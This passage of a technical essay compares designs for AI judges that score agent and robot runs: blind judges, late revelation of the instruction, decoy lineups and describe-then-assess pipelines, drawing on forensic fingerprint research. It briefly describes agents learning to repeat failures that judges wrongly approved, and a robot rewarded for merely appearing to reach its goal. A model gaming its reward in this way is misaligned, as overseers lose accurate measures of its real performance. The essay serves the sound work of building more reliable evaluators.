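A developer who trains a model on approved runs can usually replace lost successes by collecting more runs, provided that new runs are cheap. With an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, collecting 1,000 approved successes takes about 11,100 runs with the informed judge and 14,300 with the blind one. The informed judge would also approve about 5,300 failures, and the blind judge about 2,600. But the blind judge will be more likely to discard successes whose instructions contain prohibitions or unusual details, so the new model will be trained on fewer examples of how to follow them.

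In reinforcement learning, approving failures is more dangerous than rejecting successes, because the agent learns to repeat the failures. Rejecting successes at random mostly slows learning. Rejecting the same kind of success every time is worse, because if the judge never detects that an agent has kept to a price cap, the agent gets no reward for keeping to it.

Either error is a problem for a benchmark, because it has to measure how often an agent succeeds. With the informed judge, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would score 57%, and one that succeeds 47% of the time would score 70%. With the blind judge, they would score 25% and 44%. The true difference of 37 points shrinks to about 14 with the informed judge and 18.5 with the blind one. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them, but the rates may differ between agents.

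When an agent usually succeeds, hiding the instruction from the judge adds more errors than it removes. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a judge checks each result before the user receives it. Out of 100 runs, the blind judge would stop about three more failures than the informed judge, but it would also reject 18 more successes. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the blind judge is better only when the agent succeeds less than about 62% of the time. That threshold is higher when a wrong approval does far more harm than a retry, as with a payment that can't be reversed.

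### Teaching the judge to weigh the instruction

The argument against hiding the instruction is that context also corrects judges that would otherwise be wrong. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, a warning against earlier reviews protected a judge from misleading notes but also removed more than half of the corrections that notes had prompted. Yang and colleagues found large benefits from true context when they asked models to choose which of four kinds of help a user needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 55% of the time from the images alone, 62% when also given the user's state, and 83% when given the user's intent as well.

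However, the context in that test was always true. The small model InternVideo2.5-8B scored 24% from the images alone, no better than guessing, and 74% with the state and intent. It evidently got little from the images, so it probably picked the option that best fitted the stated intent. With a false intent, the same strategy would have led it to the wrong answer.

A developer could train the judge to give the instruction the right weight instead of hiding it. Scripted robots could supply the training recordings, some paired with an instruction the robot was not following. The judge would give a probability for each goal and receive a penalty equal to the squared difference between that probability and the correct value (1 for the real goal and 0 for the other).

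Suppose the instruction names the real goal in 80% of the training runs, and one recording favors the other goal 3 to 1. The prior odds of 4 to 1 for the instructed goal become 4 to 3, so the correct probability that it is the real goal is 0.57. Over many such runs, the average penalty is 0.245 for a judge that answers 0.57, 0.297 for one that uses only the instruction and answers 0.80, and 0.348 for a blind judge that answers 0.25. Training would therefore push the judge away from ignoring either the recording or the instruction.

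A judge trained this way could still check prohibitions and small details, but it would have learned that the agent's behavior matches the instruction 80% of the time, so it would rely on the instruction too much when judging a less compliant agent. Varying this proportion during training and stating it in the prompt might help, but developers often don't know the proportion. The penalty also applies only to the probability, so the judge could still give a distorted account of what the gripper did.

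### What would make each approach right

Hiding the instruction is better if informed judges still misread behavior after such training, the behavior usually reveals the goal, the instruction doesn't leak into the recording, and the developer can accept losing successes. Hiding it also suits an evaluation meant to measure how often an agent follows instructions. Training the judge to weigh the instruction is better if the instruction's reliability is known and fairly stable, and if what the judge learns from scripted runs carries over to real agents. This training is also the natural choice when the task depends on limits that an agent obeys by not acting.

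If blind judges fail mainly because they overlook things that are visible on the screen, better models will lose less when the instruction is hidden. If they fail because the instruction's details were never in the recording, as with many of the Android tasks on which two people agreed with each other but not with the instruction, better models can only get better at guessing those details.

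## Revealing the instruction late or among decoys

A judge can use the instruction without seeing it at the start. It can receive the instruction after recording what happened, pick the instruction out of a list of plausible tasks, or compare the instruction with a description written by another model that hadn't seen it. These designs keep details of the request that a blind judge can't recover.

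### Recording the evidence first

Fingerprint examiners face a similar problem when they compare a smudged crime-scene mark with a suspect's clear print. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a mark from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven features from the initial analysis so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. Information from outside the prints can also change an examiner's judgment. In an experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

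Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner analyzes the mark alone, documents its features and states how confident each finding is before seeing the suspect's print. An earlier version allowed any number of later changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues consider this too permissive, because a change may still come from bias, and documenting it "only makes that possibility more transparent". They suggest capping the number of changes, allowing additions but not deletions, or setting stricter rules for confident findings, such as forbidding changes to them or having a second examiner review them blind.

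Ulery and colleagues recorded how fingerprint examiners revise their markings after seeing the comparison print. Each of 170 practicing examiners received 22 pairs of prints. The software showed only the crime-scene print until the examiner had marked its minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. It then revealed the other print and logged every revision. Examiners added or deleted minutiae in 90% of the cases where they declared a match, but in only 28% of those where they correctly ruled one out.

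Of the declared matches, 1,695 were correct and one was wrong. The examiner who made the wrong one had marked 17 minutiae beforehand, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13. Ten other examiners received the same pair, and none declared a match. A limit on changes would probably have prevented this error.

Strict limits would also have prevented some correct matches. In 103 of the 1,695, the examiner had at first rated the mark as good enough only to rule people out. Some researchers therefore prefer to let examiners move freely between the two prints. Examiners also agreed more about which minutiae were present after they saw the second print, but the print could have either helped them see real features or suggested the same features to everyone. A panel that reviewed a small sample found most revisions reasonable, but noted that examiners had occasionally marked features nobody could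 have detected without the other print. The experiment can't show how many errors the procedure prevents, because every examiner followed it.

Another objection is that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a reply by William Thompson, one of Dror's co-authors, in whose model irrelevant information can increase wrongful convictions by lowering the examiner's threshold for declaring a match. This reply doesn't fully apply to judges of agents, because the instruction is relevant to what the agent was trying to do.

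For the container run, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The judge watches the recording without the instruction. It writes down that the arm carried the container toward the bowl, that the gripper opened, and that the container stayed upright, with a confidence for each. It also estimates how likely the recording would be under each of several goals.
2. A program stores this record where the judge can't edit it.
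3. The judge receives the instruction along with the record and the recording. It can add details or propose corrections, but must cite the frames that support them.

The lock should cover the observations and the likelihoods, but not the probability of each goal. In the earlier example, freezing the bowl's probability at the blind estimate of 0.25 would discard the information that should raise it to 0.86. If the developer knows how often robots follow this instruction, the program can multiply the prior by the likelihoods itself, so the judge can't overweight the prior.

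If the judge now proposes replacing "the gripper opened" with "the grip slipped", a third call, again without the instruction, can show a fresh instance of the model the disputed frames and both accounts. The design requires two calls per run, or three when there is a dispute, and the model processes most of the video twice.

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the procedure that orders all the evidence by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A judge of robot runs might start with the log of gripper commands, then watch the video, and only then see the instruction. Any explanations the agent wrote should come last, since they often restate the task.

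Traces of the instruction elsewhere in the trajectory can still reveal it during the first pass. The judge may also keep to its first reading even after the instruction shows that it missed something. For example, if the user asked for an opaque phone case, the first pass may not have recorded whether the case was transparent, so the judge must be able to add that later.

This evidence comes from people, not from judges of agent trajectories. The closest experiment on models is the earlier one with fixed notes on summaries, but its judges could already see the biasing labels.

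### Picking the instruction out of a lineup

A tester can show the judge eight tasks and ask which one the agent was pursuing, instead of asking whether the run fits the instruction. One task is the real instruction and the other seven are *decoys*. The judge isn't told which task the user requested, so that information can't bias its choice. Random guessing would pick the right task one time in eight.

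The tester can also ask for a probability for each task, with all eight equally likely beforehand. If p is the probability the judge gives the real instruction, then

ratio = 7p / (1 − p)

This ratio is the likelihood of the run under the real instruction divided by its average likelihood under the decoys. If p is 1/8, the ratio is 1 and the run is no evidence for or against the real instruction.

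Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used a similar comparison to train agents in a simulated house and on Android phones. They used CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into embeddings so that an image ends up close to a text that describes it. For each image the agent saw, they computed the similarity s₀ to the description of the goal and the similarities to a set of "negative" descriptions. With sⱼ for each similarity and c for a constant that controls how sharply the scores separate, the goal's probability is

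p = exp(s₀ / c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / c)

where the sum includes the goal itself. The agent received a reward of 1 if p exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the goal and any one negative is (s₀ − sⱼ) / c, so the score behaves like a likelihood ratio to the extent that CLIP's similarities track how probable the image is under each description.

CLIP encodes the image separately from the text, so the goal can't distort how the model reads the image. Agents trained only on the CLIP reward also improved on the true reward. But the method evaluates one moment at a time, so it measures whether the goal has been reached, not what the agent was trying to do. If the camera angle makes the green container appear to be in the bowl, the robot may get the reward for stopping in front of the bowl.

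The negatives were drawn at random from the tasks available in the environment and stayed fixed during training. Random selection is convenient, but the choice of decoys determines what the comparison measures:

| Decoys for "put the green container in the bowl" | What the judge must notice to choose correctly |
|---|---|
| Close the microwave, open the drawer | The robot handled the container |
| Put the tape in the bowl, put the cup in the bowl | Which object moved |
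| Put the container on the rack, put it in the drawer | Where the container was going |
| Put the container beside the bowl, put it behind the bowl | Whether it was meant to go inside |

Suppose the container run is equally likely whether the robot was aiming for the bowl or for the spot beside it, and a tenth as likely under each of the other six decoys. The judge should give the bowl a probability of 0.38, which corresponds to a ratio of 4.4. If the tester replaces "beside the bowl" with another unlikely task, the probability rises to 0.59 and the ratio to 10, although the recording is the same. The tester should therefore also report the ratio against the strongest decoy, which is 1 here because the run is equally likely under both tasks.

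The real instruction and the decoys also have to be worded in a similar style. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests robot reward models on 2,390 trajectories with 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. In one example, a model gave the same video opposite scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". If a person wrote the real instruction and a language model wrote the decoys, the judge may respond to the difference in style. Having one model reword all eight tasks would reduce this risk.

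The real instruction can also stand out because it is the only task that suits the scene. To check for this, the tester can show the judge the list with only the opening image. If the decoys suit the scene equally well, the judge should pick the real instruction about one time in eight. Researchers test police lineups in a similar way, by asking people who never saw the crime to pick out the suspect.

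*Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* reports an experiment in which altered photographs made the suspect stand out. This biased witnesses toward the suspect when they saw all the photographs together, but made no significant difference when they saw them one at a time. A tester could likewise score each task in a separate call. A judge biased toward whatever instruction it sees would then be biased toward all eight, and much of the bias would cancel in the comparison, unless the judge gives nearly every task full marks. A single call with the whole list is cheaper than eight calls, but the tester should shuffle the order, since a judge may favor a particular position in the list.

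Fingerprint researchers have tested lineups that include "fillers", prints known not to match. In one experiment in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025), 347 students compared a mark either with the suspect's print alone or with that print and three fillers. The fillers reduced false matches to innocent suspects from 36% to 13%, but also reduced correct matches from 68% to 39%. A declared match with the suspect was stronger evidence when fillers were included: it was 2.9 times as common for guilty suspects as for innocent ones, compared with 1.9 times without fillers.

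When no print matched, however, the students declared a match with some print 73% of the time with fillers and 36% without, so the fillers didn't make them more cautious. Fillers protected innocent suspects because most of the false matches were to fillers instead. A judge of agents may also tend to choose something from the list, so the list needs a "none of these" option, and the tester should check that the judge uses it on runs with no purpose.

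Experts responded differently. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners made fewer correct identifications with lineups and more often called the result inconclusive. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that lineups neutralized the effect of context on novices, and that they would also work if used only to verify earlier decisions. A developer could similarly reserve lineups for runs that a cheaper judge has approved. That would suit selecting training data, but it would miss rejected runs whose goal the first judge had misread.

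A more recent approach uses decoys in training instead of at scoring time. *RoboReward* (2026) pairs videos of successful robot runs with instructions the robot didn't carry out, or cuts the videos short to create partial successes, and trains judges on these examples along with the originals. The trained judge evaluates one instruction at a time, so scoring takes a single call. But it is again an informed judge, and whether it resists anchoring depends on how well the training examples covered near misses like the container beside the bowl.

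### Describing first, comparing later

One model can also describe the run without the instruction while another compares the description with it. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, tested this on robot videos. Their method, Describe & Assess, uses three calls:

1. A model sees the video and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. A second call receives the video and the list, but not the instruction, and describes each of the selected frames.
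3. A third call receives the instruction and the description, but not the video. It defines what success would look like and estimates the robot's progress at each frame.

The method addresses a failure that Memmel and colleagues observed in judges that were told the instruction in advance. When they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score progress at "unfolding the shirt", the model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames. They call this confirmation bias, though a model might also write such a program if it never examined what happened to the shirt.

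They tested the components separately with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The scores below measure how well the judge's ratings reproduce the true ranking of good, mediocre and failed runs, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| Judge | Without a success criterion | With a success criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One call sees video and instruction | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| Separate description, no object list | 0.343 | 0.457 |
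| Separate description with object list | 0.546 | 0.626 |

Splitting the work without the object list made the judge worse, because the descriptions omitted relevant objects or didn't identify them clearly. With the list, splitting improved the score by about 0.06 whether or not the judge also defined success. The paper's text reports gains of 0.18 from the success criterion and 0.26 from the full method, but its table shows 0.075 and 0.14. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the instruction, because no version shows the instruction to the describer. The gain could come partly from describing every frame before scoring.

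The second model's only information about the run is the description, so any two runs with the same description get the same verdict. Suppose the description includes that the arm moved the green container toward the bowl and stopped, but omits how the gripper opened. If the 3 to 1 evidence for the rack came from that detail, the description favors neither goal. The bowl's probability then stays at the earlier example's prior of 0.95 instead of falling to 0.86. Losing the detail makes the verdict depend more on the instruction, even if both models reason correctly.

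An omission can also cause a wrong rejection. The assessor is told to treat a requirement as unmet if the description contains no clear match for the object, so the robot might lose credit if the describer calls the green container "a small tub". Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that exact distances and spatial relations are hard to put into words. In one run, a robot had to pour out exactly 16 grams of coffee and stopped at 14.8. The assessor caught the shortfall only because the description included the reading on the scale.

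The object list can still reveal the instruction to the describer. A list containing only the container and the bowl would practically give away the task. The list may also name an object that isn't there. If the instruction mentions a banana and the table holds only an ice cream cone, the describer might report a banana.

Even without the instruction, the describer's output may include a guess about the robot's purpose. Its prompt forbids any judgment about what the robot is trying to accomplish, but in one printed description the gripper is touching a light switch and "attempting to manipulate it". The assessor then receives a guess like this as if it were an observation.

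With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three calls cost about 3.5 cents and took 24 seconds per run. The method raised that model's ranking score from 0.515 with a single call to 0.620. It did not improve Gemini 4 Argon's score on the same benchmark, and the researchers suspect this is because the model had trained on the benchmark's data.

Memmel and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot that was supposed to put fruit in a bowl but kept grasping an ice cream cone. Its success rate rose from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward's scores instead, the robot ended at 5%. TOPReward scores a run by the probability a model assigns to the answer that the run matches the instruction. It ran on a different and probably weaker model, so the design of the judge may explain only part of the difference.

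In another test, they paired every video in a set with every instruction. Their method consistently scored mismatched pairs zero, which single-call judges without robot training failed to do. The test resembles a lineup, but most of the 14 tasks in their own benchmark involve different objects, and the assessor's prompt requires a score of zero when all the required objects are missing. The method could therefore pass much of this test by checking which objects were present, without interpreting the robot's movements.

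A harder version would combine the blind description with a lineup of near misses. The first call would list the objects named in all eight tasks, so the list wouldn't reveal the real task. The describer would then write one account of the container run, and the assessor would compare it with all eight tasks in one call. This would still take three calls per run. The prompt should also ask the describer to report the gripper's opening and the container's final position every time, because it can't infer from the object list alone that those details matter.
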